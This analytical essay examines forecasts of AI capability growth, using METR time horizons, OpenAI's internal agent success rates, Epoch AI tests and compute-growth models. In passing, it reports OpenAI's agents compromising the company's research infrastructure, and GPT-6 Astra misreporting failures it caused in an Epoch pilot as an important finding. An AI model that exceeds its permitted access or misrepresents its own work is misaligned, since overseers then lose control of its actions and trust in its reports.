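In his December 2025 essay, Patel centred an argument about general AI on weak transfer. One of his examples came from a conversation with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a standard problem, so a company could easily train a model to do this task.

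Patel thought this reply missed the point. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist's next task would be different but equally specific. Building a training process for each such task would cost more than it saved. People are valuable because they pick up such tasks from a little instruction and experience. Patel inferred from the companies' spending on environments that models were not close to learning this way, and he thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

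The inference isn't conclusive. A company might pay for environments because they bring in revenue now, even if it expected better learning methods within a few years. Building environments may also lead to those methods, if training on enough different tasks teaches a model how to learn new ones, as Barnett and colleagues predict.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people, was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason he changed his mind was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics.

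Computers can check much of the work in mathematics, so progress there is better evidence of how far direct training can go than of how well skills transfer. It doesn't show that a model can learn how a particular laboratory prepares slides. But parts of AI research are easy to measure too. If models became excellent AI researchers, they might find the learning methods that Patel considered missing. He could then be right that models lacked those methods, even though his earlier timeline was too long.

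The AI researcher Nathan Lambert also expects fast progress, but thinks it will stay narrower. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that models will be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips, because so much of this work has a measurable target, such as training speed or the cost of an answer. Companies have already cut the cost of serving some models by 10% to 30% after release, and Lambert expects AI agents to cut it much further.

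Better engineering makes experiments easier, but Lambert doesn't think it will make models "dramatically different in nature". He expects much near-term progress to come from using more inference compute with current tools. He accepts that economically valuable superhuman abilities may not appear outside maths and coding. In other sciences, he thinks models will be very good at connecting findings from small fields whose researchers rarely meet, but he is unsure whether that will start a new era of discovery or just speed up the existing one.

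Lambert also complains about the quality of RL environments. Many researchers told him that much of what they buy is poor, although the leading companies still get a clear return on it. He thinks many of the faults can be fixed. Bad environments, rather than RL itself, could explain some of the weak transfer seen so far, because a model trained with a flawed grader learns that grader's quirks.

Patel and Lambert now disagree less about the next two or three years than about what follows. Lambert thinks it is reasonable to expect pretraining research to be automated within that time, at least for choosing model designs and data of the current kind, which is close to Patel's forecast for AI research. But Patel expects models to reach expert level in every field by 2030, while Lambert doesn't expect ability in engineering to extend to everything else in this way. Maths and coding results can't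 settle this disagreement, because both of them expect models to excel there. The judgment tasks are more relevant, and models have improved on them but remain weak.

### Why weak transfer might not show in METR's trend

METR chose its tasks to capture the skills needed for research and software engineering, so RL on those skills can sustain METR's task-length trend even if the skills don't carry over to other work.

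Suppose better pretraining adds one doubling a year to horizons in every field, and RL on software adds another 2.3 a year to the software horizon, so the software horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Suppose also that some share of RL's contribution carries over to a field in which companies do no RL. The table uses these illustrative numbers to show how the horizon would grow in that field.

| Share of RL's gain that carries over | Doubling time in the other field | Growth there in two years |
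|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6 months | 102-fold |
| 50% | 5.5 months | 20-fold |
| 25% | 7.6 months | 9-fold |
| 0% | 12 months | 4-fold |

The software horizon grows 102-fold in every row, so software results alone can't distinguish full transfer from none. But the other field's horizon after two years would differ by a factor of 25 between those two cases. If the companies' progress shifted from pretraining towards RL on software, growth in the other field would slow while the software trend stayed the same.

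Weak transfer could still slow the software trend if longer projects need more judgment. A bug report describes the problem to fix, but a project lasting several months also involves choosing what to build and noticing when a plan no longer makes sense. A model might write excellent code for weeks and still fail because of one bad early decision.

A simple model shows how this would affect the horizon. Assume that mistakes in carrying out the work and mistakes in judgment occur independently, each at a steady rate per hour of human work. Let E be the horizon if only mistakes of execution occurred, and J the horizon if only mistakes of judgment did. The chance of completing a task of length t is then

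2^(−t/E) × 2^(−t/J)

and the overall horizon h, where that chance is 50%, satisfies

1/h = 1/E + 1/J

When E is much shorter than J, judgment hardly matters, and h grows almost as fast as E. Once E is much longer than J, h can grow only about as fast as J. In the next table, E starts at 40 hours and J at 400 hours, and E doubles every 3.6 months.

| | Judgment doesn't improve | J doubles every year |
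|---|---|---|
| Horizon at the start | 36 hours | 36 hours |
| After one year | 201 hours | 268 hours |
| After two years | 364 hours | 1,148 hours |
| Doubling time in the first year | 4.9 months | 4.2 months |
| Doubling time in the second year | 14 months | 5.7 months |

In the first year, METR would have trouble telling either case from an unchanged trend. Growth would slow sharply in the second year if judgment had not improved. Even if J doubled every year, the overall doubling time would lengthen to nearly nine months in the third year and then approach 12 months.

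Whether this happens on METR's benchmark depends on how METR writes its long tasks. A month-long task with a complete specification and a full set of tests removes most of the decisions a person would face in a month of real work. Greenblatt estimated very long horizons for such tasks, which suggests that weak judgment does not limit models much on them. Weak judgment is more likely to lower a model's horizon on TH2 than on TH1.1, because TH2's tasks are more open-ended.

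## Does the trend show up in real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most work, so a good check on the trend is how often AI agents finish the tasks people give them at work. OpenAI has published such figures for its own research staff. Judging by these figures, the length of task that agents complete half the time is much shorter than on METR's tests, but it has grown at close to the same rate.

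### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described how its researchers use coding agents, which write and run code on their own. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at their assigned tasks, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. Tasks that are hard to check were probably excluded most often, so these figures may also favour verifiable tasks, though less than METR's do.

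A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), compared March with October using an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

| Estimated human time | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development.

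Agents succeed more often when researchers can step in. In the September data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If that also held under the updated method, agents in March succeeded at more than 26% of tasks of this length, counting successes both with and without help. Some interventions rescue a failing agent and others only save time, but the figures for unaided success count tasks with either kind as failures.

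This difference helps explain OpenAI's announcement in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. If the success rate keeps falling with task length as it does between the two October bands, agents would complete about 18% of 16-to-32-hour tasks unaided. But a system can need human direction and still meet OpenAI's definition of an intern.

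### From success rates to doublings

Doubling a success rate doesn't mean doubling the time horizon. To compare OpenAI's figures with METR's, convert them to log-odds, as in METR's formula. For two-to-four-hour tasks, the change is

ln(0.46/0.54) − ln(0.23/0.77) ≈ 1.05

Each doubling of the horizon raises the log-odds by b, which the usual ratio between METR's 50% and 80% horizons puts between about 0.54 and 0.69. With b at 0.65, the change is

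1.05 / 0.65 ≈ 1.6 doublings

in seven months, or one doubling every 4.3 months. The log-odds for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose by 1.28, which gives 2.0 doublings, or one every 3.5 months. METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months lies between the two.

The calculation assumes that success falls as steeply with task length on OpenAI's tasks as on METR's, by 0.65 in log-odds per doubling. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check because the bands are one doubling apart. The drop in log-odds from the shorter band to the longer was 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. The assumed value is within that range, but the curve seems to have become shallower. Using 0.69 or 0.46 throughout gives doubling times from 2.5 to 4.6 months, depending on the band.

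Another way to estimate the 50% horizon is to draw a separate line through each month's two points and find where it crosses 50%. With each band placed at its geometric middle, the horizon is about 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, which implies a doubling time of five months. This method doesn't use METR's slope, but it has to extend March's line well below two hours, where these figures include no data.

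All of these estimates are faster than METR's old seven-month trend. They don't show whether growth sped up or slowed within the seven months.

### Different tasks in October

OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, and the effect could go either way.

Researchers may have learned which tasks suit agents. In the September report, agents were doing more of every kind of research work, especially technical help and monitoring training runs. Agents are good at monitoring, so a shift towards it would raise the average success rate even if the models had stayed the same. Moving a tenth of tasks from serving code (25% success) to monitoring (79%) would add about five percentage points. To explain the whole rise from 23% to 46%, 43% of tasks would have to move, which seems unlikely within a single length band.

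Researchers may also have given agents harder work as they came to trust them. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied people who use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through personal accounts. The share who submitted at least one task estimated to take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting OpenAI's tasks by length controls for longer requests, but not for requests of the same length that are vaguer or harder. If two-to-four-hour tasks in October were as hard as tasks twice as long had been in March, the horizon would really have grown by 2.6 doublings instead of 1.6.

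More inference compute could account for some of the gain too. OpenAI valued the median researcher's agent use at just over $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Total running time rose less. It started at 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that it reached 5.7 per researcher. Spending per hour of running time therefore seems to have roughly doubled, although this compares a median with an average. Researchers had also moved to more expensive models, and the models' behaviour and the surrounding software had changed. Without the cost of each completed task, it is unclear how much the extra spending improved success.

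### A gap of 33 times

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the internal data to criticize forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam estimated METR horizons from models' ECI scores and compared them with horizons for real work at OpenAI and Google, all at 80% success. The estimated METR horizon was 33 times as long as the real-work horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times as long as either company's.

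Naam put the frontier's 80% horizon for 1 September at 26.7 hours, 133 times the figure for OpenAI and 177 times the figure for Google. That implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The 33-fold and 41-fold ratios are smaller because they compare each company's work with an estimate for the corresponding model. If they use the same internal horizons, the benchmark estimates for those models are between six and seven hours.

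Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It found that some parts of the work were becoming automated, but that people remained involved and still did much of it.

A ratio of 33 is a little over five doublings. If internal and benchmark horizons both double every 3.6 months, agents reach a given horizon on real work about 18 months after they reach it on the benchmark. A forecast that treats METR's hours as hours of ordinary research work would then be about 18 months too early, even if its growth rate were right. Naam also disputes the growth rate and says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* predicts. If that continued, the lag would keep growing.

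### Is the internal horizon growing more slowly?

OpenAI's figures are compatible with both rapid growth in the 50% success horizon and slow growth in the 80% horizon. Extending the two monthly lines to 80% success gives horizons of 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, close to the 12 minutes implied by Naam's ratios. Over that period, the 80% horizon grew by about 30%, while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

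The difference comes from the change in slope. Agents improved more on the longer tasks, so the October line is shallower and rises more slowly to 80% as tasks get shorter. METR's curves can do the same. The 80% point is also more than three doublings below the middle of the two-to-four-hour band, so a small error in the slope moves it a long way. For example, if agents had completed 32% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes, more than double its March value.

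Four months is also a short time to judge a trend. On 20 July OpenAI shut down its agent training system after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, then restored the system with much tighter restrictions. RL training compute fell sharply while teams adapted. This may have delayed improvements that would otherwise have reached researchers before October, so the slow growth between June and October may be partly temporary.

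A low 80% horizon matters to anyone who wants to delegate work without checking it. A researcher can often use an agent that succeeds half the time if its failures are easy to spot, but a company that wants agents to run a whole project needs much higher reliability, which has improved less according to OpenAI's figures.

### Objections to the comparison

Naam's essay discusses three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead, and some of the tasks may be impossible.

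The choice of index matters most for the largest ratios. GPT-6 Astra's estimated 80% horizon is seven to ten hours, roughly a third of the 26.7 hours that Naam reconstructed for the frontier on 1 September. Yet Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 shared the highest ECI score. Converting ECI scores into horizons may therefore have made the frontier look stronger than TH2 does. Using seven to ten hours instead of 26.7 would reduce the 133-fold ratio to between 33 and 50. The original 33-fold ratio wouldn't shrink because it already uses a benchmark horizon of six to seven hours.

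If Anthropic's agents are ahead of OpenAI's, that couldn't explain the 33-fold ratio either, because the ratio compares OpenAI's internal work with OpenAI's own models. But such a lead might make OpenAI's staff a poor guide to what the best agents can do elsewhere. Naam notes that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. That figure can't be converted into a time horizon. Leading meant completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude supplied some of the ratings.

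Impossible tasks could matter much more. METR can check that a task has a solution before giving it to a model, but a researcher may ask an agent to reproduce a bug that doesn't exist, or to finish a job that requires access the agent doesn't have. If a fifth of requests at every task length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time, and an agent that also failed some of the possible tasks at every length would have no 80% horizon.

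The next table shows what OpenAI's figures would imply for the possible tasks if a fixed share of all requests were impossible. It uses the same straight lines as before.

| Impossible share | 50% horizon, March to October | Doubling time | 80% horizon, March to October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51 minutes to 2.2 hours | 5.0 months | 13 to 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 15% | 1.1 to 3.5 hours | 4.1 months | 17 to 34 minutes | 7.3 months |
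| 30% | 1.5 to 5.7 hours | 3.6 months | 25 to 78 minutes | 4.3 months |

If 30% of requests were impossible, OpenAI's agents would have improved at almost exactly METR's latest rate, and the October curve would have the slope of 0.65 assumed earlier. That share may be too high, since agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, but other kinds of request could fail more often for reasons outside the agent's control. Even 15% would greatly weaken the case for slow growth at 80% success.

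Even if 30% of the tasks were impossible, the 80% horizon of 78 minutes would still be only about a fifth of the benchmark-based figure for OpenAI's models.

### Whose hours?

Some of the remaining gap may come from how each organisation measures human time. METR times people who are new to a project, and on METR's own code they took five to 18 times as long as the maintainers. An OpenAI researcher knows the company's code, so a job that takes the researcher three hours might take a METR contractor two or more working days.

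At 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is about 40 hours, 18 times the 2.2 hours estimated from OpenAI's October figures. If OpenAI's time estimates assume someone who knows the project, the difference in background knowledge could explain more than half of that ratio on a logarithmic scale, and possibly all of it. It explains none of the ratio if the estimates assume a capable person new to the project. Neither case would change the growth rate, provided OpenAI made its March and October estimates in the same way.

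METR gives the model all the information it needs for a task. At a company, some of that information may be in a colleague's head or an old conversation, and finding it is part of the job. Better access to company records could therefore make agents more useful without any improvement in the underlying model, and METR's benchmark wouldn't measure this gain.

### Epoch AI's own jobs

OpenAI's figures rely on an AI classifier to judge success. Epoch AI instead tested models on work its employees do, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. Its October test used six models and 11 tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average.

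Epoch AI counts a score of 65% as a failed task. If an employee had submitted any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported the failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgment, which is consistent with METR's results.

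Newer models also fall short in real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two with the highest ECI scores, and none met the standard for an employee.

Such a strict standard says little about the rate of progress. Suppose a task has ten criteria, and a model has an independent chance of meeting each one. The chance of meeting them all is then:

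| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model could improve steadily from 65% to 80% on each criterion and still fail nearly every task. Further gains could then let it take over many tasks within a short time. But Hong and colleagues warn that models may already be meeting the easier criteria, so the rest could take longer than one would expect from the average score.

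Epoch AI removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first attempt, and staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test useful, but it also holds down the average score, so comparing averages without accounting for the change would make progress look slower than it was.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index allows a rough comparison over time. It gives agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. People compare the results with a paid professional's work and decide whether a client would accept them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of projects to this standard when the index came out. Claude Fable 5 later completed 15.8%, nearly twice as many as Claude Opus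 4.8.

That is a rise of about two in log-odds. With the slope used for OpenAI's tasks, it would mean three doublings of the time horizon. The index came out in October 2025 and Fable 5 in June 2026, so the doubling time would be between two and three months.

The estimate is fragile because the index covers only 240 projects, as a reader of Hong and colleagues noted, so the original 2.5% was six projects. A few more early successes would have made growth look much slower. The Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better software for working as agents. The conversion assumes that success on these projects falls with length at METR's rate, which nobody has shown. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress happens only where a computer can grade the answer.

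Freelance projects also leave out much ordinary work. Before the AI starts, someone has found the client, agreed on what the client wants and collected the files. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the index to correlate with usefulness, but don't think a high score would mean that AI could do a whole profession.

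### Passing tests and acceptable code

Software can pass every automatic test and still fail a human review. It may duplicate existing code, ignore the project's conventions or make later changes harder. METR has found that software maintainers would reject many AI solutions that pass automatic tests.

The effect on the trend depends on whether the share of passing solutions that maintainers accept changes with task length. If they accept two-thirds at every length, a model needs a 75% chance of passing the tests to have an even chance of acceptance. With b at 0.6, the task length at which it has that chance is about 3.6 times shorter than its 50% horizon, and both horizons double at the same rate. If maintainers accept a smaller share of longer solutions, because there are more decisions to object to, the horizon for acceptable code is shorter still and may grow more slowly.

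Companies can train models to write more acceptable code once they can measure how acceptable it is. FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding-agent company Cognition, requires models to solve difficult tasks with code that meets the standards of a production codebase. According to Anthropic's results, reported in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part, compared with 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still failed most of those tasks, but it more than doubled the score of its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

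## Will compute growth or AI-run research set the pace?

AI agents that do useful work at AI companies can speed up the development of the next models. That could keep time horizons growing quickly even if RL brings smaller gains. Slower growth in compute would make time horizons grow more slowly, because companies need compute both to train models and to test new ideas.

Since 2024, horizons have grown faster than compute alone can explain. METR thinks AI is now the main reason Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. How long this pace can last depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much compute companies can add.

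### If compute sets the pace

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled what slower growth in compute would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon h depends on training compute C multiplied by A, a measure of how good the training methods are. Doubling A has the same effect as doubling C. Better methods come from experiments, so A changes over time according to

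dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here E is the compute a company uses for experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A adjusts until A^β grows as fast as E^λ, and then stays constant:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

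Whitfill and colleagues combine this with two observations from the years up to 2025. Time horizons grew at a constant rate, and so did OpenAI's compute for research and development (R&D). In the model, both can be true only if the horizon follows a power law, h ∝ (A × C)^γ. If training compute and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth rate of h = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of compute

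The growth rate of the task-length horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute, measured on a logarithmic scale. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore doubles the time the horizon takes to double. Better methods can't make up the difference, because finding them also takes compute.

Comparing models within a family is a partial test, since they share training methods but differ in compute. Whitfill and colleagues used Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which cover about a 10,000-fold range of training compute. With horizon and compute both on logarithmic scales, straight lines with the same slope for each family explained 91% of the variation in horizons within the families. Correcting for how well each model's size matched its amount of training data raised this to 95%.

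But the largest models fell somewhat below the line. The Qwen horizons were estimates from other benchmarks, and the measurements for Llama were less careful than METR's usual ones. Both families also date from 2024, before makers of open-weight models began large-scale RL for reasoning. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat the test as decisive.

OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending have compute growing at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Under those projections, the model predicts a 50% horizon of one working month in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month seven years later than the trend implies.

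The slowdown delays the 80% milestone more because more of the growth towards it happens after the slowdown begins. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and both double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about 16 months after the 50% horizon does. If growth fell to a third of its old rate, that gap would widen to four years, adding nearly three years to the delay.

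Horizons have since grown much faster than the seven-month doubling time the projection relied on. If they keep doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow from GPT-6 Astra's working week to a working month by mid-2027. The 80% horizon, now about seven to ten hours, would reach a working month in early 2028. Both would happen before much of the projected slowdown, so the long delays would apply to longer tasks instead. For example, if growth fell to a third of its rate once the 80% horizon reached a working month, reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take another 39 months instead of 13.

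### How fast compute is growing

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart in the November issue of *The Epoch Brief*, who also report some signs of further slowing since 2024. Those signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

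Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Because new chips add to those that companies already have, growth in the total will settle at about 2.5-fold a year if sales keep growing at that rate. It was already close over the latest year, at 2.6-fold, according to Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

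In the data that Whitfill and colleagues used, OpenAI's compute and the time horizon grew at almost the same rate, so the constant in front of compute growth is about one. The table uses that value to show how quickly the time horizon would double under different measures of compute. The spending figures come from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Doubling time of the horizon in the model |
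|---|---|---|
| Chips sold, 2023 | 6-fold | 4.6 months |
| Chips sold, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9.1 months |
| All chips to date, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7.0 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4-fold | 6.0 months |

Compute grows faster than spending because each dollar buys more of it every year. If the price of compute halves every two years, as in the earlier example, the doubling times in the last two rows fall to 5.8 and 4.8 months. But spending includes the cost of serving customers, so compute for R&D may have grown more slowly than this.

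A doubling time of 3.6 months would require compute to grow tenfold a year. No measure in the table shows compute growing nearly that fast, so each increase in compute must have come with a larger gain in the horizon than it did before 2024. The shift to RL is one likely reason.

Slower compute growth could still matter. If the constant in the model has risen permanently, the horizon's growth rate is still proportional to the growth rate of compute. A company whose compute growth fell from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold would see a 3.6-month doubling time lengthen to 5.4 months. Leading companies' compute can grow faster than the world's supply only if they take a larger share of it. A company that starts with a tenth of the world's compute and grows fourfold a year, while the total grows 2.5-fold, would need all the world's compute within five years.

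Capacity to run AI agents, which AI-run research depends on, has grown faster than raw computing power. Li estimates that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, helped by chips better suited to this work. But Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that spending on agents by the OpenAI researcher at the 90th percentile doubled in about five weeks last summer, to $7,500 a day at list prices. Even if the real cost is a tenth of that, dprkay expects only a few more doublings before it becomes unaffordable. At that rate, spending would grow more than a thousandfold in a year, and no plausible increase in capacity could support that for long.

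The main model leaves out research labour, so it can't account for AI speeding up AI research without more compute. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour and show that the result holds if labour grows about as fast as compute, but AI could make labour grow much faster. Suppose that labour and experimental compute matter equally for finding better methods, and that better methods and training compute contribute equally to growth when all these inputs grow together. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, tenfold yearly growth in effective labour would then shorten the doubling time from 9.1 months to 6.6.

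### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from a METR team that worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis.

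The main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main public evidence for METR's overall judgment of a roughly twofold speed-up on well-specified tasks, with a range of about 1.3 to 3.

METR's other analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4-fold. METR suggests Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A 1.4-fold speed-up would shorten a five-month doubling time to 3.6 months.

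The index can be converted roughly into time horizons. dprkay gives the recent AECI trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the speed-up. If seven points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the doubling time would have fallen from about 5.5 months to 2.9. But the seven-point figure comes from a different version of the index, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

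METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It thinks other factors probably influenced the first increase in late 2025, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI can't yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this could change soon.

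Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at the 80% figure. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect confidential information that could help other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing evidence includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

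The assessment had other limits. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

A companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), considers what Anthropic's models could do in July. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

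### One jump or a steeper line?

The scores of unreleased models kept rising faster than the old trend after Claude Mythos Preview, which doesn't fit the explanation that Mythos alone made the trend look steeper. Mythos was a large improvement on Anthropic's earlier models, and a single jump can steepen a trend line even if progress is equally fast before and after it. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could support that explanation, but including the latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

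dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope. With the jump at Mythos, the later line was 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. In another version, the steeper line began ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for it to affect research. That gave a ratio of 1.69.

Both versions support a lasting speed-up, though smaller than METR's central estimate. They don't imply much slower progress now, since dprkay puts the slope for Mythos models at 27 to 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice that rate only recently.

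The steeper slope could have causes other than AI help. Of the 11 Anthropic researchers whom METR quotes, one named hiring as the biggest factor and another ranked it among the top two. dprkay also suggests that the index may tend to produce straight lines, because companies train for existing benchmarks while researchers design new ones in response to the latest models. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that some of the apparent change could be noise.

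### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI is doubling the pace of progress, it must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates this speedup by working backwards from METR's result. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, so better methods must account for the whole speed-up. If methods made up a share s of the earlier progress and total progress is now P times as fast, then progress in methods must be

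m = 1 + (P − 1)/s

times as fast. When P is two, m is three if methods made up half of earlier progress, and 2.5 if they made up two-thirds. This agrees with Cotra's range of about 2.5 to three, which Cotra widens to two to three because of the uncertainty in METR's figures.

Better methods depend on labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, and compute for experiments has not sped up, progress in methods rises with the square root of labour. Labour must then be m² times as productive, or four to nine times. The next table shows the same calculation for METR's range. It includes only the 80% of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI, and assumes that methods made up half of earlier progress.

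| Total speed-up at Anthropic | Speed-up from AI alone | Progress in methods | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.24 times | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | 6.0 times |
| 3 times | 2.6 times | 4.2 times | 17.6 times |

Cotra raises the central estimate to about ten times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Researchers then need more and more help from AI just to keep the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar gain of about 12 times from internal models.

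Cotra means a larger gain than a tenfold increase in staff would bring. It is as if every researcher had ten days for each day in the outside world, including for meetings, reading and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* used the same concept in April, calling it "serial labor acceleration", and described even a fourfold gain as very unlikely at that point. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

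Anthropic's code output also suggests a large gain. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) tried several economic models, all of which implied that researchers were more than twice as productive. For example, if research depended equally on code and other work, eight times as much code would yield about 2.8 times as much research. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

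Kwa assumed that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but agents may write longer code or build things that people would have skipped. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

Cotra's estimate also depends on how fast compute for experiments has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more compute as well. Tadepalli uses a formula from Greenblatt:

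software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If only labour increased, it would take about five times as much to make software progress 2.4 times as fast. If compute rose in proportion, 2.4 times as much of each would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the software speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

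METR's statement about training compute doesn't settle this, because a company can expand its experiments faster than its main training runs. If Tadepalli is right, part of the recent speed-up depends on compute and would weaken if compute grew more slowly.

### A trial with one task

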